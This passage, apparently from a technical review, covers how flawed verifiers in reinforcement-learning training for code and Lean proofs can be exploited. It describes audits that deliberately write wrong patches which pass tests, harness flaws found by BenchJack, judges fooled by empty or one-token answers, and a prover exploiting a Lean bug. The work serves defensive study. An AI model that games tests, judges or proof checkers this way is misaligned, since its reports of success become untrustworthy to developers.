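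Weak tests are also common in larger software projects. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench tasks and found that about one in five patches previously counted as solutions were wrong, though nobody had asked the agents that wrote them to fool the tests. Of the faulty patches, 46% had errors in their basic logic and 29% fixed the main case but missed related ones. If the stronger tests are right, the original suites had a precision of about 80%, compared with about 99% for the mathematics checkers.

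Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often a language model can pass a task's tests with a deliberately incorrect patch. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that engineers had screened for fairness. Each task describes a bug in a real project, and hidden tests grade the patch that a model submits. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches meant to change the program's behaviour and still pass, then ran each patch against the project's own tests in an isolated container. The model had three rounds, and in the last two it was given the logs of its failed attempts. An incorrect patch passed on 9 tasks in the first round and on 14 (28.5%) by the end. The calls to the model cost $6.04.

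Rajan repeated the audit on R2E-Gym, a collection of 4,578 tasks, with one attempt per task. Of the 16 sampled tasks that gave a usable result, 4 accepted a wrong patch. Rajan calls this 25% a lower bound because further attempts could only add to the count. With so few tasks, though, the single-attempt rate itself could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

The sample from SWE-bench Verified is also limited, since all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve software projects. The container run shows that a patch passes the tests, but the patch is wrong only if the model changed the behaviour as intended. Zhang found that about half of the apparent false positives were correct programs, which is a reason for some caution here. On the other hand, Rajan used a single model as the attacker, and a stronger or more persistent one might have broken more tasks.

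Rajan also compared how 134 published submissions to the benchmark did on the 14 exploitable tasks and on the other 35. After an adjustment for difficulty as rated by engineers, pass rates were 14.1 percentage points higher on the exploitable tasks, and 123 of the 134 submissions did better on them. Rajan takes this as evidence that models do submit wrong patches that pass. The evidence is weaker than the number of submissions suggests. A pass rate doesn't separate correct patches from wrong ones, and every submission faced the same 49 tasks, so anything else that made those 14 easier would raise every submission's pass rate on them. The other 35 might also have stricter tests that reject more correct patches.

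### Repairing weak tests with a language model

To decide which tasks to repair, Rajan gave each a quality score:

$$Q = 0.35\,V + 0.30\,(1-H) + 0.20\,F + 0.15\,D$$

$V$ measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, and $H$ is the share of the attacker's wrong patches that pass. $F$ measures how well the test results agree with a language model's assessment of the patches, and $D$ estimates from other models' pass rates how useful the task is for learning. Rajan chose the weights by judgement. Tasks that score above 0.70 stay unchanged, those between 0.40 and 0.70 go to repair, and the rest are discarded. Only 12 of the 50 tasks Rajan scored were at or below 0.70, so at least two of the 14 with a known loophole scored high enough to stay unchanged. A developer worried about exploitation should look at $H$ on its own.

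For the 11 tasks in the middle band, a language model wrote new tests to block the known wrong patches. A language-model judge assessed whether each test would block them and approved repairs to 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran a sample of eight approved tests. Six failed on the official, correct patch, including one that required a function to decode HTML characters when the function is meant to encode them. Of the other two, one worked as intended and the test runner could not collect the other.

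Rajan therefore added a gate before the judge. The gate runs each new test against the official patch and discards any that fail. It rejected 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%). With the surviving tests alone, only 3 of the 11 tasks would have counted as repaired. Letting the model try again after a rejection raised the count to 9 and cost $3.60. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different kinds of test.

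A test can pass this gate and still reject every correct patch except the official one. The loop also relies on the judge's prediction that a new test will catch the wrong patch. A developer could check this prediction by running the test on that patch, as Rajan did in the earlier re-check.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Overly strict tests were a main reason that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct patch need not share. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description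 left out. One set of tests imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a patch that fixes the bug still fails if it doesn't use that name.

This audit found tests that reject correct patches, although Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence of tests that accept wrong ones. It was unlikely to find many lenient tests because OpenAI selected tasks that looked unsolved, and a task whose tests accept wrong patches tends to look solved. Because of this selection, the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks it represents are 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI's and Rajan's results are compatible, since one benchmark's tests can accept wrong patches on some tasks and reject correct ones on others.

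Strict tests can require details that the task description omits, which rewards a model for already knowing them. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the official patch or the exact task text for some tasks, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of these, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task description did not. A model pursuing the intended goal could draw on the same memory, so the score reflects exposure to the answers regardless of the model's intent.

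OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, with causes including overly strict tests, vague or misleading prompts, and lenient tests. Engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while an AI-assisted review of the same tasks put the figure at 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found lenient tests to be the most common fault. Task selection may explain part of this disagreement, because OpenAI's initial filter used records of failed attempts, which reveal strict tests more readily than lenient ones. Anyone auditing a test suite for loopholes should therefore sample tasks at random and read the patches that passed.

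Both faults are unsurprising in tests from real projects. Programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the task description omits. They had no need to define every acceptable solution.

### Harnesses that a model can alter

A flaw in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and reports the result, can help a model on every task, while a weak test usually helps it on only one. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for such harness flaws. The agent first maps where the evaluator handles anything that a model controls, then searches for known kinds of flaw, and finally builds an exploit and runs it to confirm the score. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and may use only the information and actions available to a model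 in a normal evaluation.

The researchers applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, with tasks ranging from software engineering to web browsing. On nine of them its exploit got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The audit recorded 219 flaws of eight types:

- The model and the evaluator share an environment.
- The evaluator relies on results that the model can change.
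- The reference answers are within the model's reach.
- The evaluator executes material that the model submitted.
- The model has more permissions than it needs.
- A language-model judge follows instructions hidden in a response.
- The string matching is too loose.
- The scoring logic has gaps.

The first two types were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger. One mistake in the harness can matter more than many bugs that each affect one task.

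The type of flaw also determined whether a patch helped. A coding agent patched each benchmark, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four already kept the model well separated from the evaluator. Up to three rounds of patching reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10% on all four and to zero on two. On SWE-bench Verified and several others, BenchJack found ways around the patches, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need to be redesigned.

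### From a benchmark flaw to a training reward

A flaw in a benchmark means some response can earn the score without doing the task. If developers train on the same tasks with the same harness, their reward has the same flaw. Many training environments resemble these benchmarks, but a developer may have isolated the harness better or written different tests, so each environment needs its own audit.

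Finding a flaw in an audit also doesn't prove that a model would find it in training. BenchJack's agent could study the evaluator's source code, which a model in training may never see, and Rajan's attacker was explicitly trying to write wrong patches. But training involves far more attempts than either audit made, and it rewards the model for any that succeed. The effect of a flaw on the trained model can also vary. In Zhang's experiments, leaky tests raised the training reward without harming accuracy on new problems.

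Strict tests also affect benchmarks and GRPO training differently. In a benchmark, a test that no correct patch can pass lowers every score. In GRPO training, such a test has no effect while every response fails, but if one response passes, training strongly reinforces whatever made it pass.

### Language-model judges as a fallback

Developers can reduce wrong rejections by adding rules to an answer checker, but every rule covers only a few more ways of writing an answer. A language model can recognise that 45° equals π/4 without a special rule. Huang and colleagues therefore tested a combination in which the rule-based checker goes first and a language-model judge reviews only the answers that it rejects. An answer passes if either accepts it, so the error rates combine as

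$$\rho^-_{\text{both}} = \rho^-_{\text{rule}}\,\rho^-_{\text{judge}}, \qquad \rho^+_{\text{both}} = \rho^+_{\text{rule}} + (1-\rho^+_{\text{rule}})\,\rho^+_{\text{judge}}$$

where the judge's rates refer to the answers that reach it. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face checker missed 12.3% of correct answers, and the judge with the best recall missed 16% of those. The formula gives a combined false-negative rate of 2.0%, close to the measured 2.4%. The false-positive rate can only stay the same or rise.

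The fallback helped in training. Under a rule-based checker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rules alone averaged 55.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for one trained with a small general-purpose judge as the fallback. When GPT-4o graded the same benchmarks, the difference fell from 3.2 to 2.0 points. The judge also adds computation, and Gupta and Joshi put the extra training time for a similar combination at 25.7%.

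A larger problem is that a judge can accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 problems from MATH in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The Youden index was 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. One reward model for mathematics showed the opposite pattern, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

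Huang and colleagues saw a model in training exploit such errors. They had fine-tuned their small judge on examples where its verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. Its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that the rules reject. With the improved judge as the fallback, training went normally until about step 450, when the reward surged. GPT-4o graded a sample of the model's responses at each saved checkpoint and found no matching improvement. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. Accuracy then fell and the training run collapsed.

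The researchers then tested a range of judges with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted 35.0% of answers that began with a phrase meant to sway it, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. General-verifier, the most accurate judge on ordinary answers, accepted 28.5% of wrong answers that came with an assurance that they were correct. Two xVerify judges, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the main kinds of deceptive answer. One of them was also among the most accurate on ordinary answers, so developers don't always have to give up accuracy to get robustness, though they still need to measure the two separately.

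In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and consisted of openers such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them even though it had the reference answer. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten such empty responses, including a colon and a blank space. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Newer judges may do better, but specialised training did not always prevent this error, since General-verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the MATH problems. Neither asking a judge to reason first nor taking a majority vote reliably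 helped. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the errors substantially.

A fallback judge can thus turn a verifier with many harmless errors into one with a few errors that earn a model a lot of reward. The rules rejected answers over their format, which any model can correct. But a model that answers with just a colon, which the judge accepts on most problems, earns reward without solving them. Putting a rule-based checker in front of the judge doesn't prevent this, because the checker rejects the colon and passes it on to the judge.

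Zhao and colleagues made a judge harder to fool by training it on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. Its acceptance rates for the ten empty responses fell to nearly zero, and it still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. They tested the retrained judge only on fixed sets of responses, and a model in training could still discover an opening sentence that the 20,000 examples don't cover.

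## Finding the errors in proof checking

Proof checkers are the strongest argument for automated verifiers because a checked proof covers every case of the theorem, whereas a test suite tries a program on only a few inputs. The remaining errors are in the wording of the theorem or in the software that handles the proof, and auditors have to look for each kind in a different way.

### What the kernel guarantees

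Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A user writes a claim in Lean's language, called a formal statement, and then a proof of it. Few people write out every logical step. Most use short commands called tactics, which can, for example, simplify an expression or search the library for a useful fact. Lean's front end expands the tactics into a proof term, which records the whole argument explicitly. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that term against the rules of Lean's logic.

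*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. Mistakes by the model, its tactics or the front end can't get an invalid proof accepted, because a correct kernel rejects any term with an invalid step. Nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid, so the model gains nothing by making it long or confident, which might sway a human rater.

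What the kernel establishes is that a proof term proves a formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, divide the path from a problem to a score into five steps:

| Step | What can go wrong | Does the kernel's guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone poses an informal problem | The claim is false or ambiguous | No |
| A person or model writes the formal statement | It differs from the informal problem | No |
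| A model writes a proof | A step is invalid | Yes |
| The kernel checks the proof | The proof never reaches the kernel, or exploits a bug in it | No |
| The test harness reports a score | It misreads the result | No |

### Mis-stated theorems

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one from another has to return a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. For example, 2 − 3 = 0.

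This rule spoils a problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 formal statements. The problem concerns two sets of numbers. M contains every number of the form $a^2+1$, and N contains every number of the form $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. The expected answer is that M lies inside N. In ordinary arithmetic this is right, because $b^2-4b+5$ equals $(b-2)^2+1$, so N contains everything in M and also the number 1. But the formal statement uses natural numbers, which changes the values for small $b$:

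| $b$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b^2-4b+5$ in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| $b^2-4b+5$ in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In Lean's version, N no longer contains 2 but M still does, so M is not a subset of N. The formal statement is false and can't be proved, so a model that solves the original problem correctly gets no reward, which is a false negative.

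Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect. An olympiad problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, is about an endless word of a's and b's that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest such number. An early formal statement expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N be a period of the word. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean, which contradicts the requirement.

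In Lean, as in ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A model can prove this theorem in a few lines by pointing to the case of 0, without using anything about the letter patterns in the problem. The same lines would prove that 1 = 2 under those hypotheses. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement, but the kernel could not detect the loophole because the short proof is valid.

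A model could also use such a proof in good faith, since it does prove the statement as written. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, resolved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by finding a trivial proof of a formal statement weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake before. If the developers wanted a solution to the original problem, the proof is still a false positive, regardless of how the model found it.

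An auditor can often tell from the type of mistake whether it will raise or lower the reward. An extra hypothesis or a missing part of the conclusion makes a theorem easier to prove. In one version of miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, a problem requires a proof of an inequality but omits the second half of the original, which is to determine when the two sides are equal. A missing hypothesis makes a theorem harder to prove or false.

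A false theorem, like a test that no correct patch can pass, has no effect in GRPO training as long as the proof-checking software is sound. But if a bug lets a model prove false claims, only responses that use the bug pass, so a training set with many false theorems would strongly reinforce the first working exploit.

### How common mis-stated theorems are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about risky patterns, such as a division where the checker could not establish that the divisor is nonzero. A warning can be a false alarm, since the statement may rule out zero in a way the checker misses. For 398 findings, the checkers produced a certificate that Lean can verify, such as specific numbers that make the theorem false.

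These totals are not error rates. The audit counted each version of a benchmark separately, and miniF2F appears seven times, including twice with identical formal statements. A problem can also have several findings. With one version of each benchmark, the counts are as follows:

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full version | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
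| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original version | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench stands out for its use of axioms and placeholders, which can let a solver cite a claim instead of proving it. The checkers flagged 199 such uses. The other four benchmarks have about 2 certified findings per 100 problems. The count also varies by version, ranging from 0 to 13 for miniF2F.

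The certified findings leave out most mistakes of meaning, such as a dropped condition, because an automatic checker has no access to what the problem's author intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore also gave language models the informal and formal versions of 92 problems and asked about six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. At that precision, a language model can reduce how much a person has to read, but a person still has to read what it flags.

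To see how defects change scores, the researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and the provers' pass rates fell on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements. The two effects can partly cancel, so an ordinary pass rate is no evidence that a benchmark's statements are sound.

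### Errors in the software

A bug that lets a model prove a contradiction can help it on every problem, because any theorem follows from a contradiction, while a mis-stated theorem usually helps on one problem. Researchers have found such contradiction bugs in Lean's front end, compiled code and kernel.

The front-end bug affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. A tactic called `apply?` searches the library for a fact that would complete the current step. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, it could fill that step with a hidden placeholder without logging an error. Lean normally warns when a theorem uses a placeholder, but if the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped processing the theorem before it issued the warning or sent anything to the kernel. A harness that checked only for error messages then recorded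 the theorem as proved.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three false proofs of this kind among those credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. One of the problems is to prove that the area of a block of 1s in a certain $n \times n$ matrix is at most $n$. The model restated the inequality and wrote `apply?` where the argument should have been.

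Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, and they don't show how often the trick earned reward in training. Still, both proofs printed in the paper take an unnecessary detour through the theory of infinite sizes, and that detour caused the type error. The repeated detour looks more like a learned habit than an accident.

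The proofs ran on Lean 4.9.0, a much older version than the one that fixed the bug. Updates to Lean and its library often break existing problems, so developers have a reason to keep a training harness on an old version. A model in training may therefore still be able to exploit a bug that the Lean team has fixed.

Compiled code is another weak point. Lean's `native_decide` tactic proves some claims by running compiled code and trusting the result, so anyone who accepts such a proof relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a September 2026 post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in a function that extracts part of a string, which the company's researchers found while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave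 an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. Together these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and that contradiction can be used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem or its negation. The kernel was not at fault, and the Lean team removed the mismatch within five days of the report.

The kernel itself failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel had skipped a check on part of certain data-type definitions, and that the disproof hid an invalid expression there. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, and his team posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. Ordinary proofs could not have triggered the bug, because the front end catches the invalid expression.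 Triggering it required a program that passed a definition straight to the kernel, which a model can write if the harness lets it submit arbitrary Lean code.

AI systems have made kernel bugs easier to find, but there is little evidence that models exploit them unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, an account from December, Lean developer Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The DeepSeek case is compatible with this, because the model could have tried a tactic that happened to pass and been reinforced for it, without trying to find a bug.

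### Defences and their gaps

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, proposes four checks before believing that an AI-written proof is correct: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Compiling is also risky because Lean code can run arbitrary programs. The post's author sandboxed Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before trying to compile it on his own machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. A training harness that compiles a model's submissions needs the same isolation as one that runs the model's programs.

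Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which may try to mislead. Developers should check proofs from a training run as if they were possibly malicious, even if they have no reason to suspect the model of deception, since training can reinforce a trick that nobody intended.

**Listing the axioms.** An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, and the command `#print axioms` lists those that a given theorem depends on. The listing exposes the Trail of Bits proof, because `native_decide` adds an axiom. It also exposes visible placeholders and axioms that the model added. It can't expose a kernel bug that yields a contradiction without an extra axiom. The command is also ordinary interface code that may have bugs.

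An overly strict list of permitted axioms can also cause correct proofs to be rejected. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem that depends on two of Lean's three standard axioms in version 4.35.0 and on all three in version 4.36.0, although neither the theorem nor its proof changed. A harness that permitted only those two would reject the proof after the upgrade.

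A tool called comparator checks a model's proof against a fixed statement of the theorem. The developers state the theorem in a challenge file, the model supplies a solution file, and comparator confirms that the solution proves the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms. Rute (2025) had proposed a tool of this kind, partly to avoid relying on the axiom-listing command. Comparator prevents a model from swapping the theorem for an easier one. It doesn't catch mistakes in the challenge file, and according to release notes from Lean (2026), the July kernel bug could be exploited even against comparator.

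Some challenges also ask the model to supply a definition, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the model must prove that its answer is true exactly when a conjecture is true, it could give the conjecture itself as the answer, which would make the proof trivial. The documentation on Lean's package site therefore requires another check of every such definition, possibly by a person.

**Using independent kernels.** A proof that exploits a bug in one kernel should fail in another that doesn't have the bug. But the Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, through an unrelated bug that nanoda's current version had already fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the case as a reason to doubt the whole approach. He knew of no instance in which an independent checker had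 caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed.

Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an AI system from OpenAI had found further bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them, so a second kernel can block exploits that the official one would accept. Paulson's observation may still hold, because no false proofs using these bugs were in circulation. But the two kernels have to be independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code.

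*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now ship with Lean. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction if the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. Errors in the compiler or in the software that runs con-leche could still cause a false acceptance, so its developers also produced a version in another programming language, where the same error is unlikely to recur. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

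Checking a proof with more kernels does not detect a mis-stated theorem. The website Artificial Wasteland used Xena's four questions to review the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

**Testing for contradictory hypotheses.** Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, replace a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and run the same proof again. If it still compiles, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. This test would catch the short proof of the CombiBench problem if that proof derived the contradiction directly. But a model could use the contradiction to prove a false intermediate claim, then finish with steps that work only for the real conclusion. That proof wouldn't compile with the meaningless conclusion,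 so it would pass the test. Developers can reduce the risk by searching for contradictions in the hypotheses before training, although an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none.

### When a person fixes the statement

Suppose a person writes a correct formal statement, the model can't change it, and the software has no bugs. Then every invalid proof fails, and every valid proof passes unless it exceeds a time or memory limit. In the earlier formula for the reward gap between an exploiting model and an intended-goal model, $a_E$ and $a_I$ are both 1 and $b_E$ and $b_I$ are both 0, so the gap is zero. No version of the human raters or test suites discussed so far comes this close to removing the exploiting model's advantage.

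This result depends heavily on there being no usable bugs. If a model learned to use a bug that let it prove any theorem, $b_E$ would rise to 1 and the gap would rise to $1-c$. Under the earlier assumption that both models can solve 60% of tasks, the gap would be 0.40, five times the gap under the impressionable rater. Such a bug may be very unlikely in several current kernels, but it would have a much larger effect than one mis-stated theorem.

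The statement is easiest to get right when the problem is short and uses familiar definitions. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, for example, most problems use definitions already in Lean's main library, people review each problem, and comparator scores the solutions. But even short statements can be wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows all three numbers to be 0.

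In research mathematics, the formal statement of a theorem may be too large for one person to check easily. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the main library. In the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the existence of the proof to be the best evidence that the statement is right. But a proof is good evidence against mistakes that would have made the theorem false, not against mistakes that make it easier to prove.

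### When the model writes the statement

If the model also translates the problem into Lean, it can earn reward by choosing an easier theorem. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) illustrate this in *ProofVMM* with the inequality $\sqrt{ab} \le (a+b)/2$, which holds for all non-negative numbers. A model could add the hypothesis that $a$ and $b$ are at least 1. The new theorem compiles and the kernel accepts a proof of it, but the theorem no longer covers cases such as $a = 0.5$. In a harder problem, the added hypothesis could exclude the cases that make the problem difficult.

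Mismatches of this kind are common even where nobody is rewarded for them. Xena notes that of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and some files contain only intermediate results. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten missions in a project on faster multiplication of whole numbers. The project's platform marked five as proved, but two established only special cases of the intended claims. A reward based on the number of theorems accepted by the kernel would count all of these as successes.

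The verifier therefore needs a way to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original, which in practice usually involves a language model. Mei and Douglas tested GPT-5.5 as a judge on 471 formal statements about special functions, 289 of them wrong. It accepted 178 statements, of which 28 were wrong. Their method accepts a statement only if it passes several checks. One language model translates the Lean code back into English without seeing the code's comments, and another compares the translation with the original. Where possible, a program also evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. This method accepted 105 statements, of which 5 were wrong.

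The stricter method cut the false-positive rate from 9.7% to 1.7%, but it flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for the single judge. Its false-positive rate was higher on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, where it accepted 14 of 204 wrong statements (6.9%). The numerical check works best on formulas, and it can miss a statement that is wrong only at isolated points or that covers too small a range. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a similar trade-off between two judges of research papers. Of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash classed as formalised, 17.9% were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but recognised only 52.4% of the properly formalised results.

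Wrongly rejected statements reduce the training data, which developers can often tolerate if they filter a set of problems once, before training begins. Because the filtered statements then stay fixed, a model in training can exploit only the mistakes that the filter missed. If the judge instead scores new statements throughout training, the model can learn which weakened theorems it accepts, just as models learned to fool the language-model judges of mathematical answers. The errors in Mei and Douglas's test came from existing formalisations and deliberate alterations, not from a model trained against the judge, so the false-positive rate in training could be much higher.

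## Predicting the effect of an error from its pattern and its rate

An audit gives a developer a list of errors and perhaps a rate for each. The developer can use the rates to predict much of what training will do if the errors are random. But even a verifier with a very low error rate can ruin a training run if its errors follow a pattern that the model can learn to produce.

### Random errors weaken the signal

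When a verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, correct responses receive an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and incorrect ones receive $\rho^+$. The difference between these averages is the Youden index, $J$, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0.8 when both error rates are 10%.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference matters, and then divides by the standard deviation. In a large group, the expected advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and $q$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. If half the responses are correct, false positive and false negative rates of 10% each reduce this gap from 2.0 to 1.6, in proportion to $J$. If only one response in sixteen is correct, the false positives raise the accepted share from 6% to 15%, and the gap falls from 4.1 to 2.2.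 On hard problems, random errors can therefore reduce the gap by a larger percentage than they reduce $J$.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to model how GRPO changes a language model's behaviour on one problem. In the simplest version, if $p$ is the share of the model's responses that are wrong and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

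Everything on the right except $J$ has a fixed sign, so $J$ determines the direction of learning. When $J$ is above zero, wrong responses become rarer until they disappear. When $J$ is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong work equally often, and the model drifts without improving. When $J$ is below zero, the verifier accepts wrong work more often than correct work, and wrong responses become more common until they replace the correct ones. The equation also implies that a model that never solves a problem can't learn to solve it, because at $p=1$ nothing changes.

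Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate": noise slows learning but does not change where it ends. At $J=0.5$, they estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps. To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, the results were as follows:

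| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The experiment doesn't establish that noisy runs eventually catch up, because training stopped while their accuracies were still well apart. The theory predicts that they won't catch up if training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model, as it does in many GRPO runs. The penalty and the reward balance while some share of responses is still wrong, and a lower $J$ leaves that share higher however long training continues.

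The two verifiers with $J$ at 0.3 also gave different results, and the standard deviation in the formula may explain why. When the model solves few problems and the verifier accepts 70% of wrong work, most responses pass, so a correct response gets only a small advantage. When the verifier instead rejects 70% of correct work, the few responses that pass get a large advantage. For groups of eight, as in this experiment, the expected gap at the starting accuracy is about 0.60 with the false positives and 0.75 with the false negatives. Once the model solves more than half of its attempts, the false negatives give the smaller gap. With equal $J$, random false positives are therefore a greater problem than random false negatives on hard tasks, but a lesser one on easy tasks.

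### How much random noise models tolerate

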